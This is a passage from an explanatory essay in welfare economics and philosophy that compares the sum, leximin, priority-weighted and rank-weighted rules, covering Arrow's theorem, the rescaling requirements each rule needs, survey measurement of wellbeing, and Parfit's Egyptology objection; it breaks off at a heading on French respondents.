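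But Tännsjö doesn't accept leximin's implications for a patient like Arrow's. In his 2019 book, which Reichlin (2021) quotes in *Prioritarianism in Health-Care*, he objects that one very badly off person who gains little could drain all the resources, and writes, "This is not acceptable." Reichlin also reports that Tännsjö calls such people "utility thieves", which is an unfortunate phrase because they take only what the rule assigns to them.

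Tännsjö has two further objections, both of which arise because his version of leximin ranks people by the happiness in their whole lives. It gives priority to the young even where an older patient would benefit more. It can also leave someone in severe pain without help because their life has been happier overall than another person's. In Arrow's example, this version would require funding the costly life-saving procedures for infants who have been ill for most of their lives, but not for old people who have had good lives, as long as others who have had worse lives can still be helped.

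## What each rule needs to know about people, from Sen in 1970

Tännsjö's version of leximin requires someone to judge whose life has gone worse, but not by how much. The sum rule instead depends on the size of each gain and loss, regardless of who is worse off. During the 1970s, economists worked out which comparisons between people each rule requires. They started from Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can meet a few modest conditions without such comparisons.

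### Arrow's impossibility theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow looked for a method that turns each person's ranking of the options into one overall ranking. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, states the conditions he wanted it to meet:

1. It gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. An option that is better for everyone ranks higher.
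3. The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose own ranking prevails whatever is better for others.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four when there are at least three options.

The trouble arises because individual rankings leave out how well off each person is. Suppose policy X gives Maya and Leo wellbeing levels of (1, 9), and policy Y gives them (4, 5). Arrow's method can use only the facts that Y is better for Maya and X is better for Leo. Those facts would be the same if X gave them (5, 4) and Y gave them (9, 1), although Maya would then be better off than Leo under both policies.

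A short argument for two people, using independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, shows why this is fatal. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove that under independence and strong Pareto, only the lists of levels matter. Suppose (1, 9) ranks above (4, 5). Then (5, 4) must rank above (9, 1), because the individual rankings are the same. Anonymity lets us swap the names, so (4, 5) ranks above (1, 9), which is a contradiction. Starting with (4, 5) on top also leads to a contradiction, so the two must tie. But the same reasoning makes (1, 9) tie with (4, 6), so (4, 5) and (4, 6) are equally good, which violates strong Pareto. Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it replaces anonymity with the much weaker requirement that there be no dictator.

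It doesn't help to measure how much each person gains if every person has a private scale. Multiplying Maya's numbers by 4/3 and adding 11/3 turns her 1 and 4 into 5 and 9. Multiplying Leo's by ¾ and subtracting 2¾ turns his 9 and 5 into 4 and 1. If each scale has its own zero and its own unit, nothing distinguishes the two cases. (Learned reward models, which fix no common scale between people, raise the same difficulty.)

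One could drop independence and infer how strongly people feel from how many other options they place between two candidates. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont 1985) quotes an example that Luce and Raiffa used in 1957 to object to such a proposal. One voter ranks 98 unavailable candidates between the two real ones, while another cares about a single issue and sorts all the candidates into two camps. The first voter outweighs the second by 99 steps to 1, but that is no evidence that she cares more. The example is also an objection to Edgeworth's idea of counting just-perceivable increments of pleasure.

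Arrow's restrictions make more sense for voting than for judging which outcome is better. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that a political procedure must take people's preferences as given and deal with attempts at manipulation. Someone trying to work out which policy is better can use whatever they know about people's lives.

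### Which rescalings must leave the ranking alone

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen started from a number for each person's wellbeing under each option, instead of just each person's ranking of the options. These numbers are partly arbitrary, just as the same mass can be written as 1 kilogram or 1,000 grams. If two sets of numbers contain the same information, they should lead to the same overall ranking of options. Each assumption about which wellbeing comparisons make sense therefore determines which rescalings of the numbers must not change that overall ranking.

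| What we can compare | Rescalings that must not change the ranking | A statement that then has meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Any increasing function, with a different one for each person | Maya is better off under Y than under X |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Under X, Maya is worse off than Leo |
| Gains and losses | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount, then add a constant that may differ between people | Y benefits Maya by less than it costs Leo |
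| Levels and gains | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount, then add the same constant for everyone | Both of the statements above about Maya and Leo |
| Levels, gains and ratios (a true zero) | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount | Maya is four times as well off under Y as under X |

Two climbers who set their altimeters to zero in different valleys can compare how far each has climbed, but not who is higher. Using Celsius or Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer or which of two rises in temperature is larger. It can change whether one day is twice as warm as another, because neither scale has a true zero.

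The less information the wellbeing numbers contain, the more rescalings must leave a rule's ranking of policies unchanged. The next table applies several of these rescalings to policies X and Y. The square-root rule is the priority-weighted rule at α = ½, and the rank-weighted rule counts the lower level twice and the higher level once.

| Change to the numbers | X | Y | Sum | Leximin | Square-root rule | Rank-weighted |
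|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 9) | (4, 5) | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Take every square root | (1, 3) | (2, 2.24) | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Square every number | (1, 81) | (16, 25) | X | Y | X | X |
| Add 5 for Maya only | (6, 9) | (9, 5) | X | X | X | X |
| Add 100 for everyone | (101, 109) | (104, 105) | X | Y | X | Y |
| Multiply everyone by 100 | (100, 900) | (400, 500) | X | Y | Y | Y |

If we can compare only levels, the square roots measure wellbeing as well as the original numbers do. The sum is higher for X on one of these measures and for Y on the other, so ranking by the sum requires more information than levels. Leximin selects Y on both measures, because an increasing function never changes who is worst off. But adding 5 to Maya's numbers alone changes which option leximin selects, so leximin requires levels that are comparable between people. That addition doesn't affect the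 ranking by sum, because it raises both totals by 5.

Rank-weighted rules need comparisons of both levels and gains in wellbeing between people, because they order people by wellbeing and then add up that wellbeing, weighted by rank. They don't need a true zero.

The square-root rule's ranking can change when the same amount is added to everyone's level. The rule scores Y above X by 4.24 to 4, but if everyone has 100 more, X scores higher, by 20.49 to 20.44. Adding 4 is already enough to reverse the ranking. Multiplying every level by 100 doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies both scores by 10. The same is true at other values of α above zero, so the rule needs a true zero but no particular unit.

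At α = 1 the rule requires even less information. It ranks outcomes by the product of people's levels, so multiplying only Leo's numbers by 10 multiplies both products by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. People's units can therefore differ, as long as each person's scale has a true zero and every level is positive.

### How the sum and leximin follow from different information

d'Aspremont and Gevers derived both the sum and leximin from conditions that differ in one respect. For the sum, they assume that we can compare gains and losses but not levels. Independence, strong Pareto and anonymity then leave the sum as the only possible rule.

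The proof for X and Y takes three steps:

1. Compare X, which is (1, 9), with an outcome of (5, 5), which has the same total.
2. Since only gains and losses are comparable, we may subtract 1 from all of Maya's numbers and 5 from all of Leo's. The outcomes become (0, 4) and (4, 0). These differ only in who has which level, so they are equally good by anonymity.
3. So (1, 9) is as good as (5, 5), which is better than (4, 5) by strong Pareto.

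But this is a weak argument against caring about inequality, because step 2 erases the fact that Maya was worse off than Leo, and the assumption about information permits that step. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's insensitivity to distribution is already built into that assumption.

For leximin, the assumption is that we can compare people's levels of wellbeing but not their gains. An increasing function can turn the example's four numbers, 1, 4, 5 and 9, into 1, 1.01, 2 and 1,000,000. If we rank Y above X, we must therefore also rank (1.01, 2) above (1, 1,000,000). If we rank X above Y, we must favor the better-off person in every conflict where the four levels fall in the same order, however little that person gains. X and Y cannot tie, because Y would then also have to tie with (3, 5), which is worse for Maya and no better for Leo.

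So one side wins every such conflict, and separability ensures that it is the same side whatever the levels of unaffected people. If the worse-off person always wins, Hammond's equity condition holds, this time as a conclusion instead of a premise, and leximin follows. If the better-off person always wins, the result is leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with a separate condition that they say "requires no comments".

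The sum also satisfies separability and isn't leximax, so the two lists disagree only about information. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we can compare people at all, it is natural to assume that we can compare both their levels and their gains. On their view, leximin has no real advantage when information is hard to get, even though it needs only levels. That seems right, because it is hard to imagine evidence that shows Maya to be worse off than Leo but gives no idea whether she is slightly or terribly worse off.

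### What happens when both are comparable

Deschamps and Gevers (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, considered the case in which both levels and gains in wellbeing can be compared between people. They found that any rule satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto and separability must be leximin, leximax or a form of utilitarianism that always ranks the higher total above the lower but may break ties by another rule, such as leximin.

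This excludes every rule that gives moderate priority to the worse off. Rank-weighted rules violate separability, though their rankings don't change under the rescalings. Priority-weighted rules satisfy separability, but their rankings can change, as the example of adding 100 to everyone's level showed.

Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, published in the same year, showed that continuity then leaves only the sum. By an older theorem of Gérard Debreu's, separability and continuity, together with strong Pareto and anonymity, mean that the rule adds up everyone's levels after transforming them by some increasing function g. The remaining task is to show that g is a straight line, and a shortened version of the argument goes like this. Let u be the level at which two people are together as well off, for the purposes of the ranking, as one person at 0 and one at 1. Because the ranking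 survives common rescalings, the equivalent of any two levels must lie the same fraction u of the way from the lower to the higher. Set g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, so that g(u) = ½. Then:

- the equivalent of 0 and u is u², where g is ¼
- the equivalent of u and 1 is 2u − u², where g is ¾
- the equivalent of u² and 2u − u² is 3u² − 2u³, where g is ½

Since g is increasing, it equals ½ only at u, so 3u² − 2u³ = u. The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is u = ½. Two people halfway between any two levels are therefore as good as one person at each, which makes g a straight line. The square root fails this test because two people at ¼ are as good as one at 0 and one at 1, while two people must be at almost exactly 100.5 to be as good as one at 100 and one at 101.

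Maskin noted that these rescalings can be too demanding, citing Sen's suggestion that there may be a special level below which "misery dominates". A rule that has to ignore absolute levels can't take such a level into account.

### Finding the true zero

If wellbeing has a true zero, some priority-weighted rules become usable, but only the isoelastic ones, because only they always give the same ranking when everyone's level is multiplied by the same number. These rules do not work for levels below zero. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, regards this as a decisive objection, because on a common view zero is the level of a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, and some people may be below it.

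At α = ½, the rule requires taking the square root of a negative number when a person's wellbeing is negative. At α = 3, a person with wellbeing w contributes −1/(2w²) to the score. A fall in wellbeing from −1 to −10 would therefore raise that contribution from −0.5 to −0.005, so the rule would count the decline as an improvement.

No other priority-weighted rule solves the problem while remaining indifferent to multiplication. Nebel gives a proof with four people:

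1. By continuity, there is some loss v for which (1, −v, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Doubling every level must preserve the tie, so (2, −2v, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. Transfer 1 unit from the first person to the third, and v units from the fourth to the second. Both transfers narrow a gap, so the result, (1, −v, 1, −v), is better than (0, 0, 0, 0) by the Pigou-Dalton principle.
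4. But by separability and anonymity, a second pair at 1 and −v is as good as a second pair at 0 and 0. So (1, −v, 1, −v) is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

An analyst could try to avoid negative numbers by setting zero at the lowest level that occurs under any available option, but Nebel shows that an option nobody would choose can then change the decision. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. With zero at their present level, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root rule favours helping both. If we add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off, zero moves down by 100, the first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule favours helping Bob alone.

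Setting zero at the worst possible life would avoid this. Nebel doubts that such a life exists, since any amount of suffering could apparently be greater.

### Thresholds, and the difference between a new unit and a new life

A headcount requires only a way to tell whether each person has enough, with "enough" marking the same level for everyone. It doesn't require comparing gains. Alcantud and colleagues put everybody's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the threshold a fixed place between two endpoints. Rules that add up the gaps below the threshold also require those gaps to be comparable between people. They don't require a true zero, because adding 100 to the threshold and to everyone's level leaves every gap unchanged.

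A rule with a fixed threshold can fail the requirement that multiplying everyone's wellbeing by the same positive number never change a ranking. Suppose a rule adds up wellbeing but gives extra weight to the worse off below 50. In Nebel's example, it ranks (45, 45) above (60, 30), although the totals are equal. If every level doubles, the outcomes become (90, 90) and (120, 60). Everyone is now above 50, so the rule ranks the two equally.

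A wellbeing number can double because the person is really twice as well off or because the analyst has switched to a unit half the size. Sen pointed out in 1977 that the rescaling conditions treat these cases alike. It would be absurd for a change of unit to affect what we should do, but a real change in wellbeing might, since it isn't absurd to think that inequality matters less once everyone has a wonderful life. The rule may therefore be responding to real changes in wellbeing rather than confusing units.

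Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with outcomes of (40, 70) and (50, 50). Suppose a rule adds up wellbeing unless somebody falls below 30, in which case it gives priority to the worst off. It ranks (40, 70) higher. If everyone's wellbeing then halves, the outcomes are (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the rule ranks the equal one higher. If the analyst then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), though nobody's life has changed since the previous step. The rule should still select the equal outcome, but a formula that uses only the numbers can't, because it selects (40, 70) whenever it is given these figures.

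Morreau and Weymark solve this by recording the scale along with the numbers. In the smaller unit the threshold is then 60 instead of 30, so the rule gives the right answer. Nebel similarly proposes applying rules to quantities, such as 2 units of wellbeing on a stated scale, rather than to the bare number 2. Analysts already do this with the Kolm-Pollak rule when they adjust κ to a new unit.

In his 2023 paper, Nebel defines rules directly on degrees of wellbeing instead of on numbers. He concludes that the rescaling conditions are further moral claims and don't follow from any limit on what we can measure. According to these claims, certain real changes in everyone's wellbeing should never affect a ranking. Nebel grants that a rule has some advantage if it satisfies the conditions, but he thinks we can reasonably reject them.

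This seriously weakens the 1970s theorems as arguments for the sum or leximin. A prioritarian can accept that wellbeing has no natural unit and still reject the condition that excludes her rule. The argument is less helpful to an analyst who has only survey answers, because defining the rule on real quantities doesn't show where the threshold or the zero falls on the survey's scale.

### From the sum to leximin by adding thresholds

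Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, share these doubts and impose no rescaling conditions. They keep anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a mild form of the Pigou-Dalton principle that the sum also satisfies. They require continuity only between neighbouring thresholds.

A threshold here is a level at which continuity fails. Any gain to someone below it, however small, outweighs any loss to people above it, provided they stay above it. Nakada and Sakamoto prove that every rule meeting their conditions uses some list of thresholds. Such a rule first compares the total wellbeing, or total transformed wellbeing, of people in the lowest band, and moves to the next band only if there is a tie.

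The number of thresholds determines which familiar rule results. With no thresholds, the rule is the sum or a priority-weighted rule. With one, it resembles the two-stage threshold rule described at the start. If every fraction is a threshold, a threshold lies between any two levels, so the worse-off person gets priority in every conflict and the rule is leximin.

Policies X and Y show the effect of the first step. The plain sum ranks X above Y. Adding a single threshold, with plain addition on either side of it, reverses that ranking if the threshold is between 1 and 8 and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

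Nakada and Sakamoto conclude that the difference between the sum and leximin comes only from the degree of continuity. This is compatible with d'Aspremont and Gevers's account, in which the difference lies in information. We need to compare gains to use the sum and levels to use leximin. When we can compare both, information no longer settles the choice, which then depends on whether a tiny gain to one person may outweigh any loss to somebody better off.

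### What answers from 0 to 10 can support

An analyst who adds up answers from a life satisfaction survey has to assume that the steps on the scale are equal and mean the same for everyone. Recent evidence only partly supports each assumption.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested in experiments how people use such scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. To see how much those departures matter, they also reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change sign if the steps were unequal to a plausible degree, and about 60% could if the answers gave only an order.

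Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unequal the steps on a survey scale are, from 0 when all steps are equal to 1 when a single step covers the whole range. If the levels in policies X and Y are survey answers, the two totals become equal when each step between 1 and 4 is worth a third more than each step between 5 and 9. With the other steps set to keep the scale as close to equal steps as possible, this scores only 0.04. They say that even at 0.1, the relation between answers and wellbeing still looks fairly close to a straight line. Survey answers would therefore give little support for ranking X above Y by their totals.

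They also find that the relative sizes of effects are much less reliable than their signs. A survey may show that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, but not how much extra income would make up for losing a job. Aggregation rules depend on such trade-offs whenever a policy helps some people and harms others.

Some conclusions don't depend on how the steps on the answer scale are spaced. If people are ranked from lowest to highest answer under each of two policies, and one policy does at least as well at every rank and better at some, the sum and leximin both favour it. Medians, headcounts and leximin need only the order of the answers. On a 0 to 10 scale, leximin favours whichever policy leaves fewer people at 0 or, if those numbers are equal, fewer at 1, and so on.

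But all of these comparisons assume that people mean the same thing by the same answer. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* describes interviews with 100 UK residents that found systematic violations of this assumption and of the assumption that points on the scale are equally spaced. For instance, many people never use the top of the scale, so an 8 from one of them may describe as good a life as someone else's 10. If people also differ in how they use the bottom of the scale, leximin could direct resources to those most willing to answer 0.

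People may also change what they mean by a given satisfaction score over time. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compare how satisfied people remember being with what respondents reported at the time. Average reported life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. After correcting for changes in how people use the scale, they find that the war had a substantial negative effect. Their correction also turns a flat American trend from 1959 to 2008 into a rising one.

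The correction is disputable because it relies on people's memories, although Prati and Senik try to allow for errors in them. They accept that the flat trend alone can't show whether people became stricter in their answers or got used to better conditions. But the Ukrainian figures are a good reason not to conclude from stable answers that the worst off are at least as well off as before.

Priority-weighted rules need a true zero as well, and the surveys don't identify one. Kaiser (2026), in *Some comments on Benjamin et al*, lists the level of a neutral life among the unsolved problems of measuring wellbeing. An analyst who applies Layard and Oparina's α of 0.48 directly to survey answers assumes that an answer of 0 is the true zero. If a neutral life is at 2 instead, people who answer 0 or 1 have negative wellbeing, and the formula can't be applied to them. If the true zero is 4 points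 below the bottom of the scale, the square-root rule favors policy X instead of policy Y.

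## Whether unaffected people should count: the Egyptology objection, from 1984

Rank-weighted rules favour the worse off without needing a true zero, so they may appeal to anyone put off by the difficulties of priority weighting. Their main drawback is that they violate separability, so people unaffected by a choice can still determine which option ranks higher. The best-known argument against letting unaffected people count in this way was first made against a different rule, the mean.

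In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit objected to the view that an outcome is better if the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is higher. On that view, a couple deciding whether to have a child should find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because the better the Egyptians' lives were, the more likely the child is to lower the average. Parfit argued that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

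### The mean and the sum when the population varies

Suppose only 100 people have ever lived: 90 ancient Egyptians and 10 people alive today, who are all at level 5. A new child would be at level 6 and would not affect anyone else.

| Egyptians' level | Mean without the child | Mean with the child | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.10 | 4.12 | +6 |
| 8 | 7.70 | 7.68 | +6 |

The mean favours having the child only if the Egyptians lived badly. The total rises by 6 either way.

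But when the population size varies, the sum rule needs a true zero, which it didn't with a fixed population. If one outcome contains an extra person, adding 10 to everyone's number raises that outcome's total by 10 more than the other's. Zero therefore has to mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

The sum rule also ranks 1,000 people at level 1 above 100 people at level 9. In general, for any population with excellent lives, it ranks some much larger population higher, even though lives in the larger one are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe one way to avoid it: subtract a positive "critical level" from everyone's wellbeing before adding. With a critical level of 2, the large population scores −1,000 and the small one 700. But under this rule, adding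 someone with a mildly good life, at level 1, makes the world worse.

The mean avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has stranger implications. If everyone else is at −10, adding a miserable person at −5 raises the mean. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) explains a further problem, which Gustafsson and Spears found in 2022 and which involves only good lives. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Bob lives alone or alongside 99 other people, who would all be at level 1. One plan puts Bob at 10 if he is alone and at 1 if he isn't. Another puts him at 2 if alone and at 11 if not. The second plan is better for Bob, because an even chance of 2 or 11 beats an even chance of 1 or 10, and it makes no difference to the others. Yet the expected mean is 5.5 under the first plan and 1.55 under the second, because Bob's wellbeing counts 100 times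 as much toward the mean when he is alone.

A supporter of the mean could answer Parfit by leaving out the dead and averaging only over people whom present choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply with an example they trace to Rabinowicz. Ana must create either a person at level 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or a person at −1, who will live in Ben's time. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

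If Ana creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so Ana's average over both periods is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that person in his average. He then creates the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5, because creating the one at 6 would give only 2.5. Ana therefore creates the person at −1. Both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Since they follow the same rule and know all the facts, the worse outcome is due to the rule.

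### Able, Baker and a stranger

For a fixed population, the mean is the total divided by a constant, so the Egyptians' wellbeing doesn't affect how it ranks the options. It can matter under a rank-weighted rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. Able and Baker can have wellbeing levels of (50, 100) or (54, 90). The third person, Rick, lives somewhere remote, such as Mars or ancient Egypt, and the choice doesn't affect him. The last row below extends the example to a case where Rick is best off.

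| Rick's level | Score of (50, 100) | Score of (54, 90) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 228 | (50, 100) |
| 70 | 390 | 392 | (54, 90) |
| 120 | 470 | 462 | (50, 100) |

With Rick at 70, Able's wellbeing counts three times and Baker's once, so Able's gain of 4 adds 12 points and Baker's loss of 10 subtracts 10. If Rick is worse off than both, Able's weight falls to 2 and the gain adds only 8. If Rick is better off than both, Baker's weight rises to 2 and the loss subtracts 20. Able therefore gets the benefit only if Rick, a stranger, has a level between Able's and Baker's.

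For a given α, a priority-weighted rule ranks the two options the same way whatever Rick's wellbeing is. It favours (50, 100) at α = 1 and (54, 90) at α = 2.

Rank weights are also less practical, because a health minister who uses them can't ignore unaffected people. The minister has to know where the patients stand in the whole population, and must first decide which population that is. The ranking may differ depending on whether that population is the minister's own country, everyone alive or everyone who has ever lived.

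Matthew Adler gives another argument for separability, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues from the idea that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. The strength of Able's claim can depend on how badly off Able is and how much Able stands to gain. If Rick's good fortune makes Able powerless, Able's own level of wellbeing already reflects that, and it is hard to see why Rick's level should affect the claim a second time. This argument is persuasive if ranking outcomes means settling a dispute between people who could gain or lose. Defenders of rank weights instead see ranking outcomes as judging how well a whole group is doing.

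### Temkin's asteroid

The philosopher Larry Temkin tries to show that unaffected people matter. In his example, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one case these inhabitants are much better off than people on other planets, and in the other they are much worse off. Their level of wellbeing and their gain are the same in both cases. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice in the second case.

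Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is equally valuable in both cases. In the first, there is also reason to regret that the asteroid can't go to a planet where people are worse off, which explains much of the example's appeal. Readers may also assume that the travellers could save their efforts for the poorer planets, but then those planets would be affected. Once it is clear that nobody else can be helped, the argument for a smaller sacrifice looks much weaker.

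Temkin also points out that poor people in the United States are well off by historical standards, and argues that their plight moves us because they are worse off than other Americans. But being poor in a rich country can leave someone powerless or excluded, which lowers their own wellbeing. The example therefore doesn't show that relative position matters apart from its effect on wellbeing.

### Buchak's cautious observer

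Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) defends rank weights more systematically. It begins with a choice between a dull job, worth 4 for certain, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a life worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, so anyone who maximizes expected value should choose the start-up.

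Buchak argues that it can also be rational to give less weight to benefits that arrive only if things go well. One cautious person might square the probability of getting each successive benefit:

| Benefit | Probability of getting it | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 unit | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The next 3 units | 80% | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| The next 2 units | 30% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The last 1 unit | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

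The start-up is then worth only 3.10, and this person keeps the dull job.

The same figures can describe a society in which 20% of people are at level 1, 50% at 4, and so on. Like Harsanyi, Buchak asks what an observer with an equal chance of being anyone would choose. If the observer squares the proportions, everyone being at 4 is better than this unequal society, even though the unequal society has a higher mean. For four people, squaring gives weights in the ratio 7, 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. Under these weights, option B is best in the original four-person example. Such odd-number weights also underlie the Gini index of income inequality.

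Harsanyi's observer could also be cautious, but expressed that caution through a curve applied to each wellbeing level separately, which produced a priority-weighted rule. Buchak's observer discounts a benefit more when fewer people get it, so the weight on one person's wellbeing depends on how everyone else fares.

Buchak argues that the observer should be as cautious as is reasonable, because a policy has to be justifiable to people who could reasonably reject it as too risky. But someone who always stays at home for fear of a car accident is unreasonable, so the observer does not go as far as maximin. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak's assumptions about equal chances and about risk are both untenable for Rawls's question about distribution.

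Buchak's later article *Relative priority* (2022) explains how rank can matter even if inequality isn't bad in itself. A link in a chain is just as strong whichever links it is joined to, but its strength matters more to the chain when the other links are stronger. Similarly, Able's wellbeing is equally good for Able however well off Rick is, but it contributes more to the group's good when Able is the worst-off member.

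Buchak answers the Egyptology objection by saying that overall good is always the good of a particular group. Suppose that in a group of two, the worse-off person's wellbeing has weight 2 and the better-off person's has weight 1. Then (50, 100) is better for Able and Baker than (54, 90), by 200 to 198, whatever Rick's level. For the group of three with Rick at 70, (54, 90) is better. Buchak sees no contradiction in this, since what is good for a family can also conflict with what is good for a country.

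The comparison with families and countries is not very convincing. Those conflicts normally arise because other people in the country stand to lose, whereas Rick has nothing at stake. Buchak acknowledges this difference and leaves open whose good a decision-maker should promote. Until someone answers that question, the rule doesn't determine which option to choose for Able and Baker.

### When the outcomes are uncertain

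In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) applies Buchak's reasoning to policies with uncertain results. In one example, a coin toss determines the wellbeing of two people, Cat and Dan. Everyone is equally cautious, with the lower of two wellbeing levels counting for three quarters and the higher for one quarter.

| Plan | Levels if heads (Cat, Dan) | Levels if tails (Cat, Dan) | Score of the distribution (heads, tails) | Value of the gamble (for Cat, for Dan) | Observer's score |
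|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| Q | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| R | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

The observer doesn't know how the coin will land or whether she is Cat or Dan, so she faces four equally likely possibilities. She weights them 7, 5, 3 and 1 and chooses R. Yet P produces a better distribution than R however the coin lands, and Q gives both Cat and Dan a better gamble than R. R therefore seems hard to justify to either of them.

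Nebel also considers two other methods. A planner who scores each possible distribution and then allows for risk can choose a plan that is worse for everyone. A planner who values each person's gamble and then applies rank weights can choose a plan that is certain to produce a worse distribution.

The underlying problem is the failure of separability, which the example of Able, Baker and Rick also shows. Suppose a coin toss puts Rick at 70 on heads and 10 on tails. One plan gives Able and Baker (54, 90) on heads and (50, 100) on tails, and a second plan swaps these outcomes. Under the 3, 2, 1 weights, the first plan gives a better distribution however the coin lands. But under both plans Able has an even chance of 50 or 54, Baker has an even chance of 90 or 100, and Rick's chances are the same, so nobody has any reason to prefer one plan to the other.

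Priority-weighted rules avoid such conflicts if people's caution about their own wellbeing follows the same curve as the rule's priority for the worse off. Rank-weighted rules cannot avoid the conflict this way here, because the example assumes only that a gamble's value for a person depends on the wellbeing levels she might get and their probabilities. This conflict is a serious problem for a theory that starts from what a rational individual would choose.

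### Very large unaffected populations

Tarsney and Thomas show that many rules that violate separability start to behave like separable ones when the unaffected population is large enough. The mean is the simplest case. If N unaffected people have a mean level of c, and an option adds n people with a total wellbeing of T, the mean changes by

(T − n × c) / (N + n)

When N is very large, N + n is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on T − n × c. This is the critical-level version of the sum rule, with c, the unaffected people's mean, as the critical level.

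For example, suppose there are 10 billion people at level 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create 100 billion new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, raising everyone to 2 gives a mean of 2, while creating the new people gives a mean of about 1.45. But if there are also 10¹⁷ unaffected individuals at level 0, creating the new people raises the mean about 15 times as much as helping the existing ones.

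That figure is plausible if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with about 10¹¹ humans in all of history. If each animal counts in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is still around 10¹³, about a thousand times the number of people alive today.

Arguments for protecting humanity's long-term future usually rely on adding up wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas conclude that these arguments may also work for someone who prefers to average it, but only if future lives are better than the average unaffected life.

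Parfit's objection still applies to the mean, because the unaffected population still sets the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average wellbeing may be slightly below zero, because most animals live short lives and many die in infancy. If the average is −0.1, adding a person at −0.05 counts as an improvement. The couple deciding whether to have a child would have less need of Egyptology, but they would have to study the wellbeing of prehistoric animals.

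Rules that penalize inequality come to resemble priority-weighted rules in a similar way. If the observer squares proportions, as in Buchak's example, the weight on a small gain is proportional to the share of people who are better off than the recipient. In a population of billions, Rick's wellbeing has almost no effect on that share.

The wellbeing levels of the other billions still matter a great deal. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 48% of people are above Able and 5% above Baker over the relevant ranges. Able's gain of 4 then counts for 3.84 and Baker's loss of 10 for only 1, so (54, 90) is better. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 200, the gain counts for 5.92 and the loss for 10.5, so (50, 100) is better. A planner who knows the overall distribution could treat the weights as fixed, which makes the rule much easier to use, but remote lives still affect which option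 is better.

Other rank-weighted rules give each place, counting up from the worst off, a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the number of people. If these weights fall towards some positive minimum, the rule approaches the plain sum as the number of unaffected people grows. If each place gets, say, 90% of the weight of the place below, the rule approaches leximin. With 86 unaffected people at level 100, this rule ranks (99, 99) above (98, 1,000) for two other people.

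This kind of rule also implies what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. Adding one excellent life, just below the best in the unaffected population, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. The added life moves everyone who is better off up one place in the ranking, which reduces the weight on their wellbeing. The Snobbish Conclusion is a strong reason to reject weights that shrink towards zero, whatever one thinks of rank weights in general.

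### What French respondents chose

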